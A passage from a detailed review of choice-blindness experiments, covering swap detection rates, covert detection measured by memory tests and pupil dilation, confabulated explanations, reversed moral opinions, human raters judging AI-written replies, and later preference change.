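The chocolate result is the best evidence that familiarity helps, since children of the same ages missed many more swaps between strangers' faces. But chocolates are also easier to name than strangers' faces, and children care about them more. A test of familiarity alone would need to compare well-known chocolates with equally distinctive ones that the children had never seen.

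The pension study gives mixed evidence on whether familiarity helps people notice a swap. Participants were eight percentage points more likely to notice for each additional correct answer on a short test of financial knowledge, which McLaughlin and Somerville interpret as an effect of familiarity. Their statistical test assumed in advance that knowledge could only help, and without that assumption the result falls just short of the usual threshold for significance. But people who already had a pension were 25 percentage points less likely to notice a swap. The researchers suggest that these people may have been less interested in the task.

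### Rewards and real consequences

Half the shoppers in Lund expected to take home the jam or tea they chose. Hall and colleagues predicted that expecting a gift would make shoppers more attentive, but it had no effect for jam. For tea, shoppers who expected a gift detected 19.6% of the swaps, and those who did not detected 46.3%. The researchers considered that a gift might make people less willing to complain, but thought it more likely that some shoppers without a gift had claimed to notice swaps they had missed. Neither explanation accounts for why the gift made no difference with jam.

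The children choosing chocolates were also no better at noticing a swap when they would really receive the one they had chosen. In Tübingen, 21 of the 41 people who judged colour photographs heard that correct answers would improve their chance of entering a raffle for €50 coupons. This had no reliable effect on reporting, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large one. Both groups also described themselves as highly motivated.

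The raffle rewarded people for judging photographs well, but gave them no reason to check which photograph came back. The gifts did give them a reason, since an unnoticed swap could leave them without the tea or chocolate they wanted, yet detection still did not rise. So small rewards do not seem to improve detection much. There must be a limit to what people miss, and Hall and colleagues accept that nobody would fail to notice going home from their wedding with a stranger.

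### Repeated swaps and suspicion

The high detection rates in the Tübingen experiments partly reflect the number of swaps. Only 10 of the 41 people who saw colour photographs, or 24%, reported the first swap at the time. The average over all eight swaps was 56%, because people became more likely to report a swap as the experiment went on. One participant said the wrong picture had now appeared twice, so at least some people were waiting until they were sure.

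Comparing only first swaps removes much of the variation. The shoppers objected at once to about 14%, the German pupils to about 10%, and the students tested by Marchant and colleagues to 13%. These rates are still below the 24% for colour photographs, but all four are far below 56%. The children's toys and chocolates remain exceptions. The children detected 54% of the toy swaps, and there were too few of these for repetition to explain that rate. They detected more than 80% of the chocolate swaps.

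Marchant and colleagues also tested what happens when people have reason to doubt the experimenter. After the first swap, two groups saw a fake Windows error and went for help. An actor playing a researcher fixed the problem confidently for one group and fumbled for the other. A third group saw no error. On the next swap, 44% of students who had met the incompetent researcher objected, compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one and 13% of those who had seen no error.

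By the third swap, the difference between the groups was no longer reliable. Detection had fallen to 30% among those who had met the incompetent researcher and risen to 29% among those who had seen no error. Even so, three minutes with the incompetent researcher had a larger immediate effect than the written warning given to the eyewitnesses.

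## Whether silence means that nothing was noticed

Three minutes with a fumbling researcher made the students much more likely to object to the next swap. Their memory for faces cannot have improved in that time, but they may have started checking the cards more carefully. They may also have become more willing to mention doubts they would otherwise have kept to themselves. If so, some students who accepted earlier swaps may have had doubts too.

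### Noticing, believing and reporting

A participant may notice that the card does not match the choice they remember and still say nothing, either because they blame their memory or because they decide not to speak up. What a swap can show about self-knowledge therefore depends on why the participant was silent. Someone who noticed nothing has lost track of their own choice. Someone who noticed the mismatch but blamed their memory remembered the choice correctly, then stopped trusting that memory. Someone who knew the card was wrong and kept quiet still knew what they had chosen, and their explanation is not a confabulation, because they do not sincerely believe that it describes their choice.

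Objections are imperfect evidence too. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found the reverse error. People very confidently rejected the face they wanted when they had reached it through an incorrect action. So a person can object because the movement was wrong, even when the face is right.

A similar difficulty arises in research on inattentional blindness. People who are busy with a task, such as counting passes in a basketball game, often fail to report something unexpected in plain view, even a person in a gorilla suit. Researchers usually ask people afterwards whether they noticed anything unusual, and treat a "no" as a sign that they saw nothing. But the answer also depends on how sure people want to be before they say yes. They may doubt that what they glimpsed counts as unusual, or worry that mentioning it will make them look inattentive. People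 who said no still do better than chance when asked to guess the object's colour, so some information about it must have reached them. Psychologists disagree about whether these people were dimly aware of the object or processed it without awareness.

Choice blindness experiments usually rely on a looser measure still, because nobody asks participants during the trials whether the card is right.

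### Looking for covert detection

*Restoring sight in choice blindness*, published in December 2025, describes two experiments that tested for covert detection, in which people notice a swap and say nothing. In the first, 41 people looked at 30 pairs of colour photographs and pressed a key to choose one from each pair. On 16 trials, they then rated the picture and their confidence, and looked at a cross for two and a half seconds. Next they saw a single photograph for five seconds and explained aloud why they had chosen it. On eight of these trials, this was the photograph they had rejected. The second experiment used a similar procedure, with 23 people choosing between black-and-white photographs of women's faces.

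An eye tracker measured participants' pupils during the five seconds before they spoke, because pupils widen when people are surprised. After the last trial, an experimenter asked whether they had noticed anything special. The researchers then revealed the swaps and gave participants a questionnaire about what they had noticed and why they had kept quiet. Finally, participants took a memory test they had not been warned about. They looked at a sheet showing all 30 pairs in a new order and marked the ones they thought the researchers had swapped.

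During the trials, people reported 185 of the 328 photograph swaps, or 56%. The researchers set aside five vague remarks, which left 138 swaps that people had clearly let pass. On the memory test, participants correctly marked 115 of these, or 83%. (The paper gives the total as 135 in one place, but its percentage fits 138.) Eight people had reported every swap, 23 some and ten none. Those ten marked an average of 6.7 of their eight swaps, about as many as everyone else.

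People's answers before they learned about the swaps are stronger evidence, because nobody had yet suggested the idea to them. When the experimenter asked whether they had noticed anything special, 30 of the 41 described the swaps and seven gave no recorded answer. The other four answered without mentioning the swaps, but three of them had reported one earlier. One of the ten people who had been silent said, "From time to time I was shown the wrong picture."

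On the questionnaire, people could give more than one reason for having said nothing. Of 13 people who had reported some swaps but not others, 11 said they thought they had pressed the wrong key and seven thought the experiment had gone wrong. Nine of the ten silent people had thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight of the ten said they had made up reasons for the pictures they were shown. One participant looked surprised at the first two swaps and said something like "Huh? I did not choose that", then gave reasons for the photograph anyway.

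The instructions may have encouraged this. The researchers had asked people which photograph they thought had received the higher rating in a photography contest, not which one they liked better. A person can explain why others might admire either picture without claiming to prefer it. One participant did roughly this, saying that both images were beautiful but that people might choose this one because it was technically good. Someone holding a photograph of a stranger they supposedly found attractive would have more trouble answering so impersonally.

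### How well people remembered the swaps

The 83% figure would mean little if people had marked most of the sheet. Psychologists deal with this problem by comparing two rates. The hit rate is the share of swapped pairs that people correctly mark, and the false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary pairs that they mark by mistake. A measure called d-prime combines them:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

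The function z converts a proportion into a position on a normal distribution, or bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 50% becomes 0, 84% about 1 and 16% about −1. People who mark swapped and ordinary pairs at the same rate have a d-prime of zero, whatever that rate is.

*Restoring sight in choice blindness* gives a d-prime of 2.73 for photographs and 1.23 for faces, but these figures include swaps that people had reported aloud. Covert detection concerns only the swaps they had let pass. People marked 83.3% of those swaps for photographs and 29.4% for faces, and their false-alarm rates were 3.3% and 8.7%:

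- Photographs: z(0.833) − z(0.033) = 0.97 + 1.84, or about 2.8
- Faces: z(0.294) − z(0.087) = −0.54 + 1.36, or about 0.8

These two results are rough estimates and do not come from the paper. They pool everyone's answers and use false-alarm rates that include people who reported most of their swaps. But the difference between the materials is large. If people had to pick the swapped pair out of two, a d-prime of 2.8 would correspond to being right about 98% of the time and a d-prime of 0.8 to about 72%, compared with 50% for guessing.

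| | Photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps reported at the time | 185 of 328 | 110 of 184 |
| Unreported swaps marked later | 115 of 138 | 20 of 68 |
| Reported swaps marked later | 160 of 185 | 58 of 110 |
| Ordinary pairs marked by mistake | 3.3% | 8.7% |
| d-prime for unreported swaps (estimate) | about 2.8 | about 0.8 |

People could identify nearly all the photograph swaps they had not reported. For faces, they marked only 20 of 68, and their usual false-alarm rate would account for about six of those. Almost all the participants in the face experiment said afterwards that they had noticed the changes, but 22 of the 23 had already reported at least one swap, so their answers are little evidence that they noticed the swaps they didn't report.

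The memory test probably underestimates covert detection of faces. People marked only 58 of the 110 face swaps that they had reported aloud, so they had forgotten, or could no longer pick out, nearly half of them. If they remembered covertly detected swaps as well as reported ones, and marked unnoticed swaps only as often as ordinary pairs, then they noticed a little under half of the 68 unreported face swaps. The same calculation for photographs gives about 96%. The true figure for faces could be higher, because saying something aloud probably helps people remember it.

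The test could also count swaps as noticed when people had missed them. A participant might look at a pair on the sheet, remember praising the left-hand picture, and realise that they prefer the right-hand one. They could then work out that the researchers had swapped the pair, even if they had noticed nothing at the time. The researchers acknowledge that people may have inferred some of their answers this way.

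The false-alarm rate may also make the test look easier than it was. Participants had explained their choices for only eight of the 22 ordinary pairs, so anyone who remembered which pairs they had talked about could ignore the other 14. If every false alarm fell on those eight pairs, the rate for faces would be about 24% rather than 8.7%, and d-prime for the unreported face swaps would fall below 0.2. D-prime for photographs would still be about 2.3. This assumption is extreme, but it shows that the memory test is weak evidence for covert detection of face swaps.

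The researchers combine the two experiments and estimate that people covertly detected 65.5% of the unreported swaps. Two-thirds of the unreported swaps were photographs, so the figure mostly describes photographs. In the abstract, the researchers go further and write that the results suggest "no failure of detection", only a reluctance to report. That is too strong for faces, which most of the classic experiments used. Later in the paper, the researchers accept that people can miss a swap if they never formed a clear memory of their choice.

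They also accept that the results may not fully apply to experiments that use sleight of hand. Still, the face results weaken one argument for the original interpretation, which is that few people in the 2005 interview could point out swaps they had not already reported. People in Tübingen also failed to point out many face swaps that they had reported aloud.

### Wider pupils

The pupil recordings avoid the problem of forgetting, because the eye tracker made them while the picture was on the screen. In the photograph experiment, 35 people had usable recordings. Their pupils widened more on swapped trials than on ordinary trials in which they explained their choice. On a standardised scale, the difference was 0.65 for swaps that people reported, 0.53 for swaps they only identified later, and 0.25 for those they never identified. The first two differences were statistically reliable. The third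 was not, but it was based on only 16 trials from 11 people.

These results fit the researchers' predictions that pupils would widen when people noticed a swap, whether or not they said so, and would behave as on an ordinary trial when people noticed nothing.

The face experiment did not fit so well. Among the 21 people with usable recordings, pupils widened reliably even for swaps they neither reported nor later identified, and by about as much as for reported ones (0.53 and 0.52). One explanation is that people noticed these swaps and forgot them before the memory test. But pupils may also widen when the brain registers a mismatch without the person being aware of it, so wider pupils on unreported trials would not show covert detection. The recordings alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

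The pupil response may also have come partly from seeing a less preferred picture, since people had rejected every swapped picture and chosen every ordinary one. The researchers matched the pictures for brightness and other features, but they never showed people a rejected picture without presenting it as their choice, so they cannot rule this out.

A research group at Lund used similar measurements to argue that people do miss swaps. In an experiment described in *Observing and influencing preferences in real time* (Pärnamets, 2015), 76 people chose between faces on a computer, with eight swaps in 36 trials. They explained each choice by picking one of six facial features, or a seventh option if they had preferred the other face. They detected 59% of the swaps. When they detected a swap, they answered faster, had wider pupils, and spent less time looking at the face and more looking at the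 options than when they accepted one. Pärnamets argues that these differences help rule out the idea that people notice swaps but keep quiet to suit the experimenter, since people who had noticed a swap should have reacted like those who objected.

*Restoring sight in choice blindness*, a 2023 paper by Pärnamets, Thomas Strandberg and three Lund colleagues, also compared unreported swaps with ordinary trials. Pupils were wider on unreported swaps than on ordinary trials, though not as wide as on reported swaps. The paper suggested that the extra width reflected mental effort and that people were unaware of the swaps. The Tübingen researchers reply that the study had no memory test, so its unreported swaps probably included both some that people had noticed and some they had missed.

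A mixture of noticed and missed swaps would produce an intermediate average like this one. If people noticed half of the unreported swaps, their pupils would widen on average about half as much as on reported swaps. A weak, unconscious reaction on every trial would give the same average. The difference between reported and unreported swaps is also hard to interpret, because preparing to object may itself widen the pupils. The Tübingen experiments showed no reliable difference, but they were too small to rule one out.

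Brain imaging leaves the same uncertainty. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* cites a 2024 study by Vogel and colleagues in which swaps produced activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, the anterior insula and the caudate nucleus, regions involved in surprise and in monitoring errors. This suggests that the brain does compare the outcome with the choice, as comparator theories predict. But the brain can register an error without the person being aware of it, and a result for all swapped trials includes swaps that people reported. Researchers in Argentina found lower confidence after unnoticed swaps, which could also mean either that people noticed the swap and didn't say so or that their brains registered it without their awareness.

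### Politeness and trust in the experimenter

If people keep quiet out of politeness, those who feel less social pressure should object more often. Remington, White and colleagues (2024), in *Choice blindness in autistic and non-autistic people*, tested this because earlier research had found autistic people less likely to go along with other people's mistaken opinions. The methods section lists 18 autistic and 32 non-autistic adults, but the abstract gives 16 and 21. Participants chose between faces in 25 pairs of women's photographs on a laptop, with swaps in five of the pairs, and ticked boxes to explain their choices. One box read "I did not intend to choose this face", and the researcher told participants about it beforehand in case they clicked the wrong card.

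On average, people in both groups detected no more than two of the five swaps, and the groups did not differ reliably. This evidence is too weak to support Remington and colleagues' conclusion that social demands do not influence choice blindness. They concede that detection may have been so low in both groups that no difference could show. They also did not measure how differently the two groups responded to social situations, and participants only had to tick a box on a laptop, which involves little social pressure.

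People also stay silent for reasons other than politeness. Most of the people in Tübingen who explained their silence had blamed a wrong key press or thought the swap was part of the experiment, and there is no obvious reason why autistic people would have these thoughts less often. Questionnaires on compliance and on the wish to make a good impression have not settled the matter either. Marchant and colleagues say these traits have consistently failed to explain choice blindness, while *Restoring sight in choice blindness* calls the results mixed.

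Experiments that change the situation have given clearer results than comparisons between kinds of people. After their experiment with the fake Windows error, Marchant and colleagues ran two more in which participants formed an impression of the researchers before the first trial. In one, an actor posing as another participant chatted with each of 41 students in the waiting room and either praised the laboratory or criticized it. On the first swap, 25% of those who had heard criticism objected, compared with none of those who had heard praise. By the third swap, the two groups objected about equally often.

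In the other experiment, 442 people online read a welcome message suggesting that the research team was either experienced or inexperienced. Again, people with a low opinion of the team detected more swaps, but only at the start. The effect was modest, and the statistical test was one-sided, meaning that it tested only for a difference in the predicted direction.

Marchant and colleagues suggest that a swap produces a noisy error signal in the participant's mind, and that people speak up only when the signal passes a threshold. Doubts about the researchers would lower the threshold. If so, people with doubts should also object more often when nothing is wrong, and they did in both later experiments. In the waiting-room experiment, those who had heard bad things objected on 2.9% of ordinary trials, compared with 0.4% for the others. There was no such difference in the experiment with the Windows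 error.

D-prime can also be calculated from the waiting-room figures. Over all three swaps, students who had heard bad things objected to 20% of them and the others to about 8%, but d-prime is about 1.1 for the first group and 1.2 for the second. The groups seem to have been about equally good at telling a swap from an ordinary trial, but to have differed in how readily they objected. This is a rough calculation based on only about eight objections to ordinary trials. It also doesn't show whether people are aware of an error signal that stays below the threshold.

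### When accepting the wrong card is reasonable

The threshold for speaking up depends partly on how likely a person thinks a swap is. Most people have never had a researcher secretly swap photographs on them, so when the photograph seems wrong, they have good reason to suspect their own memory first.

Suppose someone's memory of which face they chose is 95% reliable, so that the card seems wrong to them on 95% of swapped trials and 5% of ordinary ones. Suppose they also assume that the wrong photograph turns up once in 1,000 trials. On that assumption, 100,000 trials would include 100 swaps, and the card would seem wrong on 95 of them. It would also seem wrong on 4,995 of the 99,900 ordinary trials. So of the 5,090 times that the card seemed wrong, it would really be wrong only 95 times, or about 2%, and the person would do better to trust it.

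This calculation is an application of Bayes' theorem, which combines new evidence with how likely something was beforehand:

P(swap, given that the card seems wrong) = 0.95p / (0.95p + 0.05(1 − p))

Here p is the probability of a swap before the person looks at the card. If they catch one swap and then think that one trial in five is a swap, p becomes 0.2, and the probability that a card that seems wrong was swapped rises to about 83%. Their memory is no better than before, but now they should trust it over the card. This may be one reason people report more swaps as an experiment goes on.

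The numbers are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on how reliable the person's memory is. If it were 99.9% reliable, a card that seemed wrong would really be wrong half the time, even with swaps as rare as one in 1,000. So it is more reasonable to accept the wrong photograph of a stranger than the wrong bar of a familiar chocolate. The example also leaves out other explanations, such as a slip of the finger, which people would usually consider before suspecting a swap.

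Sleight of hand makes a swap even harder to believe in. Someone at a computer can explain a mismatch by assuming they pressed the wrong key, but someone who has just watched the experimenter slide what seemed to be the chosen card across the desk cannot. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* argues that a good trick can therefore persuade people that they misremember their own choice. These people noticed a mismatch but now hold a false belief about what they chose. If they then explain the choice, they may be sincere, so their explanation can still be a confabulation.

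If people only lacked a reason to suspect a swap, telling them to look for swaps should make choice blindness disappear, as the Lund researchers expected in 2005. But *Choice blindness without deception*, a 2023 preprint by Vogel and colleagues that Marchant and colleagues cite, reports that people still miss some false feedback when their task is to detect it. Some silence must therefore come from a real failure to notice.

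### Changes of mind

People may also notice the other picture, decide that they like it just as well, and go along with it. This is most likely when the original choice was close. In Tübingen, confidence in a choice was more closely linked to reporting the swap than to identifying it afterwards. The researchers take this as a sign that people who were unsure of their choice often noticed the swap but did not mind it. The argument is stronger for photographs than for faces, because people remembered the face swaps so poorly that a link between confidence and later identification would have been hard to find.

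Some participants' explanations fit this account. One, looking at a swapped photograph, said the two pictures were very similar and it had been a 50:50 decision. Another said both looked alike but this one seemed more vivid. Both participants correctly identified the swap on the memory test. The first remark sounds more like indifference, while the second could be a real change of mind.

A change of mind can also lead researchers to undercount detections. In the online experiment by Marchant and colleagues, participants could object only by choosing "I actually prefer the other face". Someone who had noticed the swap but come to prefer the new face could not honestly choose that option, so the researchers would have recorded the swap as undetected.

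## The reasons people give for choices they did not make

A participant who doesn't mention the swap still has to tell the experimenter why they chose the face they are now shown. Their answer might reveal what they noticed, which their silence about the swap does not. Someone who knew the card was wrong, or had no reasons for liking this face, might hesitate, laugh nervously or say very little. Johansson and colleagues recorded the answers in the 2005 experiment so that they could compare explanations for swapped and real choices.

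### How the raters compared the explanations

The researchers thought explanations of swapped choices might differ from explanations of real ones in eight ways. Four were surface features. After a swap, people would give no reason more often, say less, laugh more and use the past tense more. The past tense would be more common because people would talk about what they had thought while choosing rather than about the picture in front of them. The other four took more judgement to assess. Explanations of swapped choices would be less emotional, less specific and less certain, and people would comment more on their own choice, typically by questioning their motives.

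Raters who did not know which choices had been swapped scored the transcripts. One group tested the categories and helped the researchers refine the definitions. A new group then trained for about 15 minutes on the surface features and 45 on the harder scales before giving the final scores.

The answers on ordinary and swapped trials hardly differed. They averaged 33 characters on ordinary trials and 38 on swapped ones, and the other surface features did not differ reliably either. Raters also scored the answers from 1 to 5 for emotionality, specificity and certainty, and these scores did not differ reliably.

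The exception was comments on the person's own choice, which were reliably more common after a swap (p < 0.005) but appeared in only 5% of those explanations. A person who wonders aloud why they chose someone may sense that something is wrong without suspecting that the card was swapped.

The scores might have been similar because people found the task dull and gave flat answers on every trial. The researchers reject this explanation because the average scores were near the middle of the scale (3.5 for emotionality, 3.1 for specificity and 3.3 for certainty). But they calibrated the scales with help from raters who had scored the same transcripts, so a middling score may mean only that an answer was typical of this experiment. An answer of 30 or 40 characters also gives a rater very little to judge.

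### Counting words in longer explanations

*How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) analysed explanations from the later card experiment with 80 participants. In one condition, the experimenter asked for reasons and otherwise said as little as possible. In the other, the experimenter nodded, smiled and asked follow-up questions to keep people talking for up to a minute. Explanations averaged 20 words in the first condition and 97 in the second. After excluding detected swaps and failed recordings, the researchers had 228 explanations of ordinary choices and 163 of swapped ones.

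They counted words and pauses that might be signs of uncertainty, vagueness, emotion or deceit. The table shows some of these counts per 100 words. Hedges are expressions such as "perhaps" and "I suppose", and silent pauses are silences longer than half a second.

| | Short, ordinary | Short, swapped | Long, ordinary | Long, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges | 6.0 | 6.5 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Silent pauses | 1.8 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
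| Laughter | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Nouns | 9.1 | 7.8 | 8.9 | 7.8 |
| Positive adjectives | 5.4 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| First-person pronouns | 7.1 | 8.1 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Verbs in the present tense | 10.7 | 11.5 | 10.4 | 11.1 |
| Verbs in the past tense | 8.0 | 7.7 | 5.3 | 5.1 |

Only two differences were statistically reliable, both in the long explanations. After a swap, people used fewer nouns (p = 0.019) and fewer positive adjectives, such as "beautiful" (p = 0.016). Both results fit the researchers' expectation that people would have more details and more praise to offer for a face they had really chosen. They suggest that when people have a minute to talk, their original preference affects what they say.

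But neither difference appeared when Johansson and colleagues ran the same analysis on the 2005 transcripts. Their summary also lists 47 comparisons for the new transcripts, and two or three of those would be significant by chance even if the two kinds of explanation were identical.

The researchers also used latent semantic analysis, which measures how far apart two sets of texts are in meaning, based on which words occur in similar contexts in a large body of text. Johansson reports no difference between explanations of swapped and ordinary choices. The analysis did show large differences between men's and women's explanations, as did several of the word counts. He takes this as a sign that the methods would have detected a real difference between swapped and ordinary trials.

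The counts would probably have shown a large difference, but could easily have missed smaller ones, especially in the short explanations. Silent pauses were twice as frequent after a swap, and laughter almost twice as frequent, but people varied so much that neither result was reliable. For hedges, a rough calculation from the published averages and their margins of error gives a range from about 30% fewer after a swap to almost 50% more. People could therefore have hesitated a fair amount more after a swap without the counts reliably showing it.

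Some of the measures came from research on lying, which had found that liars use fewer first-person and third-person pronouns and more negative words. None of these signs appeared reliably after a swap. This is weak evidence that most people were not knowingly making up their reasons, as several silent participants in Tübingen said they had done. However, the liars in that research had to describe someone they liked as if they disliked them, or the reverse, which takes much more pretence than finding something nice to say about a pleasant face.

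### From similar wording to a shared process

Johansson argues that the lack of differences may mean the same process produces explanations of both swapped and actual choices. At least some explanations of swapped choices are confabulations, so people may also be confabulating when they explain choices they really made. The 2005 paper calls this a radical reading of the results. On that reading, confabulation is the norm, and anyone who thinks an explanation is truthful has to argue for it.

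The measurements cannot fully support the argument, because different processes can produce very similar talk. Someone who has eaten at a restaurant and someone who has only read the menu might recommend the same dish in much the same words, and counting their nouns and pauses would not show which of them had eaten there.

The swap may also change how people arrive at an explanation. On an ordinary trial, the participant can remember what attracted them to the face, and the card matches that memory. On a swapped trial, the card conflicts with the memory, or the memory is too weak to help, so the participant may rely on the card instead. Participants who do so may still explain their ordinary choices from memory.

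Even if one process does lie behind both kinds of explanation, participants may have been honestly describing what they now liked about the photograph in their hand rather than confabulating. The verb tenses in the table fit this reading. People used more present-tense than past-tense verbs on both kinds of trial, and about twice as many in the long explanations. This evidence is only suggestive, since people naturally say that a woman in a photograph "has" nice eyes even when explaining a past decision.

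### Reasons that fit only one face

The content of an explanation can show where it came from in a way that its style cannot. Johansson and colleagues therefore had raters compare the explanations from swapped trials with the two photographs. They sorted the explanations into eight categories, which run from the most clearly confabulated to the most clearly about the original choice:

| Category | What the explanation contains |
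|---|---|
| Specific confabulation | A feature that only the swapped-in face has |
| Detailed confabulation | An exceptional amount of detail |
| Emotional confabulation | Exceptionally strong feeling, such as "I simply love this girl" |
| Simple confabulation; relational confabulation | Remarks too general to fit one face only, such as that she has a nice face |
| Uncertainty | Little beyond doubt, such as "I don't know" |
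| Dynamic report | Comments on the person's own choice |
| Original choice | A feature that only the originally chosen face has |

Some reasons matched the photograph the person had been handed instead of the one they chose. For example, a person who had chosen a blonde woman said that they chose her for her dark hair. Other reasons matched the original choice, as when a person holding a photograph of a solemn woman said that they chose her because she smiled. The researchers put a reason in either category only when all the raters agreed.

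The categories in between are much weaker evidence. An explanation can be emotional or detailed without showing which face it is about. The researchers placed those explanations nearer the confabulated end because it seems odder to express love for a rejected face than to call it nice. Using these labels also assumes part of the answer, since a remark that fits either face, such as that the woman has nice eyes, could be a correct memory of the original choice.

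The researchers call the remark about the smile an unquestionable case of truthful report. The remark certainly concerns the original face, and it shows that the person remembered something about it. But like the reasons Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers gave, it may be wrong about what caused the choice.

This sorting works only for swapped trials. On an ordinary trial, the person is holding the photograph they chose, so a remark about dark hair could come from remembering the decision or from looking at the photograph, and it would be correct either way.

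### Arguing for the opposite opinion

It is easier to tell which side an explanation supports when people are explaining an opinion rather than a choice between faces. "She has nice eyes" may fit both faces, but an argument for banning government surveillance does not support permitting it. For *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) stopped 160 people in a park, aged 17 to 69, and gave them a questionnaire on a clipboard. One group rated general moral principles, such as whether a society should put its citizens' welfare above their personal integrity. The other rated issues then in the Swedish news, including surveillance of email, prostitution and the sheltering of illegal immigrants. Both groups used a scale from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree).

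The questionnaire had two pages. Some of the statements on the first page were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper that covered opposite versions underneath. When people folded the page over the back of the clipboard to reach the second page, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue there and came off. When they turned back, their ratings were unchanged, but two of the statements they were about to discuss now meant the opposite. Someone who had marked 8 for forbidding large-scale surveillance of email now appeared to have marked 8 for permitting it.

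The experimenter asked each person to read three statements aloud and explain their ratings. To prevent misunderstandings, the experimenter first summed up the answer by asking, "so you do agree that...?" This makes it hard to argue that people had not taken in the reversed statement. But it also meant that someone in charge of the survey had just stated the reversed opinion as the participant's own.

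The researchers excluded neutral ratings, because reversing a statement does not change an undecided person's view. They also excluded 13 trials in which the trick failed, leaving 271 reversals. People corrected 34% of the reversed principles and 49% of the reversed issues straight away, usually by saying they must have misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. In the interview afterwards, they claimed to have noticed roughly another 10% of the principles but hardly any more of the issues. Altogether, 69% of the participants accepted at least one of their two reversals.

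People corrected more reversals when their original ratings were more extreme, but they still accepted 31% of the reversals of ratings at the ends of the scale. People who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at noticing the reversals than anyone else.

Hall and colleagues gave transcripts to three raters to find out what people had argued for. The raters did not know which statements had been reversed. The researchers had removed everything the experimenter said and any direct mention of which way the person had rated the statement, so the raters used only the arguments to estimate each speaker's position on the nine-point scale. Their estimates correlated .59 with the actual ratings on ordinary trials and .71 with the reversed position on accepted reversals.

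People generally argued for the view on the page rather than the one they had stated a few minutes earlier. Hall and colleagues add that people whose ratings were more extreme argued more strongly for the opposite view. The correlation between ratings and arguments alone is not good evidence of this, because it could be high even if the arguments matched the ratings only in direction. By a stricter test, which required all three raters to agree, 53% of the participants argued at least once for the opposite of their original opinion.

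These arguments are not necessarily confabulations. Someone can honestly argue for surveillance while thinking the case against it is stronger. Only a claim that this argument led to the rating would be confabulated. Hall and colleagues suggest that the results may reveal flexibility. The issues were complicated, and a person who has thought about them may well see merit on both sides.

That explanation works best for people whose original ratings were moderate. Someone who completely disagreed with a statement and then defended it without noticing a change does not seem to have been weighing both sides when they gave the rating.

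### Reasons traced to a piece of text

Reasons can also be traced when the options are written, because a rater can search the text for the words and facts a reason refers to. The preprint *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment on the kind of work companies pay people to do when they train language models. The 50 participants each read 20 pairs of AI-written replies online and picked the better reply in each pair. On ten of the trials, they then saw one reply under a heading saying they had selected it, and typed their reasons. On four of these ten, the reply shown was the one they had rejected.

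Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. This is a low estimate of how many they noticed, because they had no button for reporting a mistake, and an answer counted as a detection only if the participant explicitly said they had not picked that reply. Criticising the reply was not enough. Eleven people objected at least once, and another nine described the swaps only in a questionnaire afterwards.

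Raters compared the typed reasons with both replies and sorted them as follows:

| Where the reason came from | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The person objected to the swap | 18 | 9% |
| The reply they had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The reply on the screen | 42 | 21% |
| Neither, because the reason was too vague | 71 | 35.5% |

One participant had chosen a reply explaining that Lucifer is called the morning star because of the planet Venus. The screen then showed a muddled reply in which Lucifer was a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised this as specific and accurate. Another participant, asked about a swapped reply on Columbus, praised the extra detail about what Columbus had wanted to do, but that detail was only in the reply they had originally picked.

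Among the 111 undetected cases that raters could trace to one of the replies, 62% of the reasons came from the reply the person had actually chosen. By contrast, the man who admired the earrings cited something his chosen woman did not wear. Wu interprets the reasons that matched the original choice as a sign of implicit memory, meaning that people kept some trace of their choice but could not say that the text had changed.

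There are simpler explanations. Participants had to justify half of their choices, so some may have had a reason ready and typed it without reading the reply on the screen. In that case the swap did not affect their explanation. Others may have noticed the wrong reply and justified the one they had chosen anyway.

Wu's participants could also skip the swapped reply on the screen, whereas a photograph takes only a moment to look at, and people in the moral survey had to read the reversed statement aloud. This may be why so many of the reasons Wu's participants gave matched their original choice.

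Many of the choices were probably also close. Participants agreed with the existing labels for these pairs only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A person with no strong preference between two replies can find something good to say about either.

The exact shares are uncertain because four language models did the initial sorting. A manual check of every case changed three classifications. Three more raters then reviewed the reasons that the first round had traced to the reply on the screen, and moved 13 of them to other categories. The reasons traced to the original reply did not get this extra review, so the procedure could shrink the on-screen category more easily. Wu accepts that human raters should check at least some of the cases.

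The raters also sorted only the reasons from swapped trials. Both replies in a pair answer the same question, so a reason can seem to match either by coincidence. Sorting the reasons from ordinary trials the same way would show how often this happens, because few of those reasons should match the reply the person rejected.

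## How an accepted swap changes later choices and attitudes

Someone who has just praised a face they rejected may forget it a minute later, or may come to like it more. Psychologists use the term "preference change" for a later shift in liking or opinion towards the option people wrongly believe they chose. Johansson, Hall and colleagues looked for this shift in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013) by asking people to make the same choices twice.

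### Choosing between the same faces again

Forty people, most of them students, chose between 15 pairs of women's faces on cards. They explained six of their choices, and for three of the six the experimenter had swapped the cards. After each explanation, they rated the face in their hand for attractiveness out of ten, then picked up the other card and rated that face. They then went through all 15 pairs again in a new order, without swaps, and chose the face they now preferred. Finally, they rated every face on its own.

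People picked the same face both times in 93.3% of the ordinary pairs they had explained, but in only 56.6% of the swapped pairs. In the final ratings, they scored their original choice 1.2 points above the rejected face in ordinary pairs and only 0.2 points above it in swapped pairs. Most of this difference came from higher ratings of the rejected face, which averaged 5.2 after a swap and 4.6 otherwise. Ratings of the originally chosen face fell little or not at all.

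These figures cover every swap, including those that people caught. Participants noticed 11% of the swaps at once and another 9% when they picked up the other card to rate it, and they claimed in the interview to have noticed a further 13%. When they reported a swap at any of these points, they kept to their original choice 82.5% of the time. When they never reported it, they kept to their original choice 43.8% of the time (about 35 of 80 pairs), which is not clearly different from chance. On average, an unreported swap seems to have removed the original preference without creating an equally strong one for the other face.

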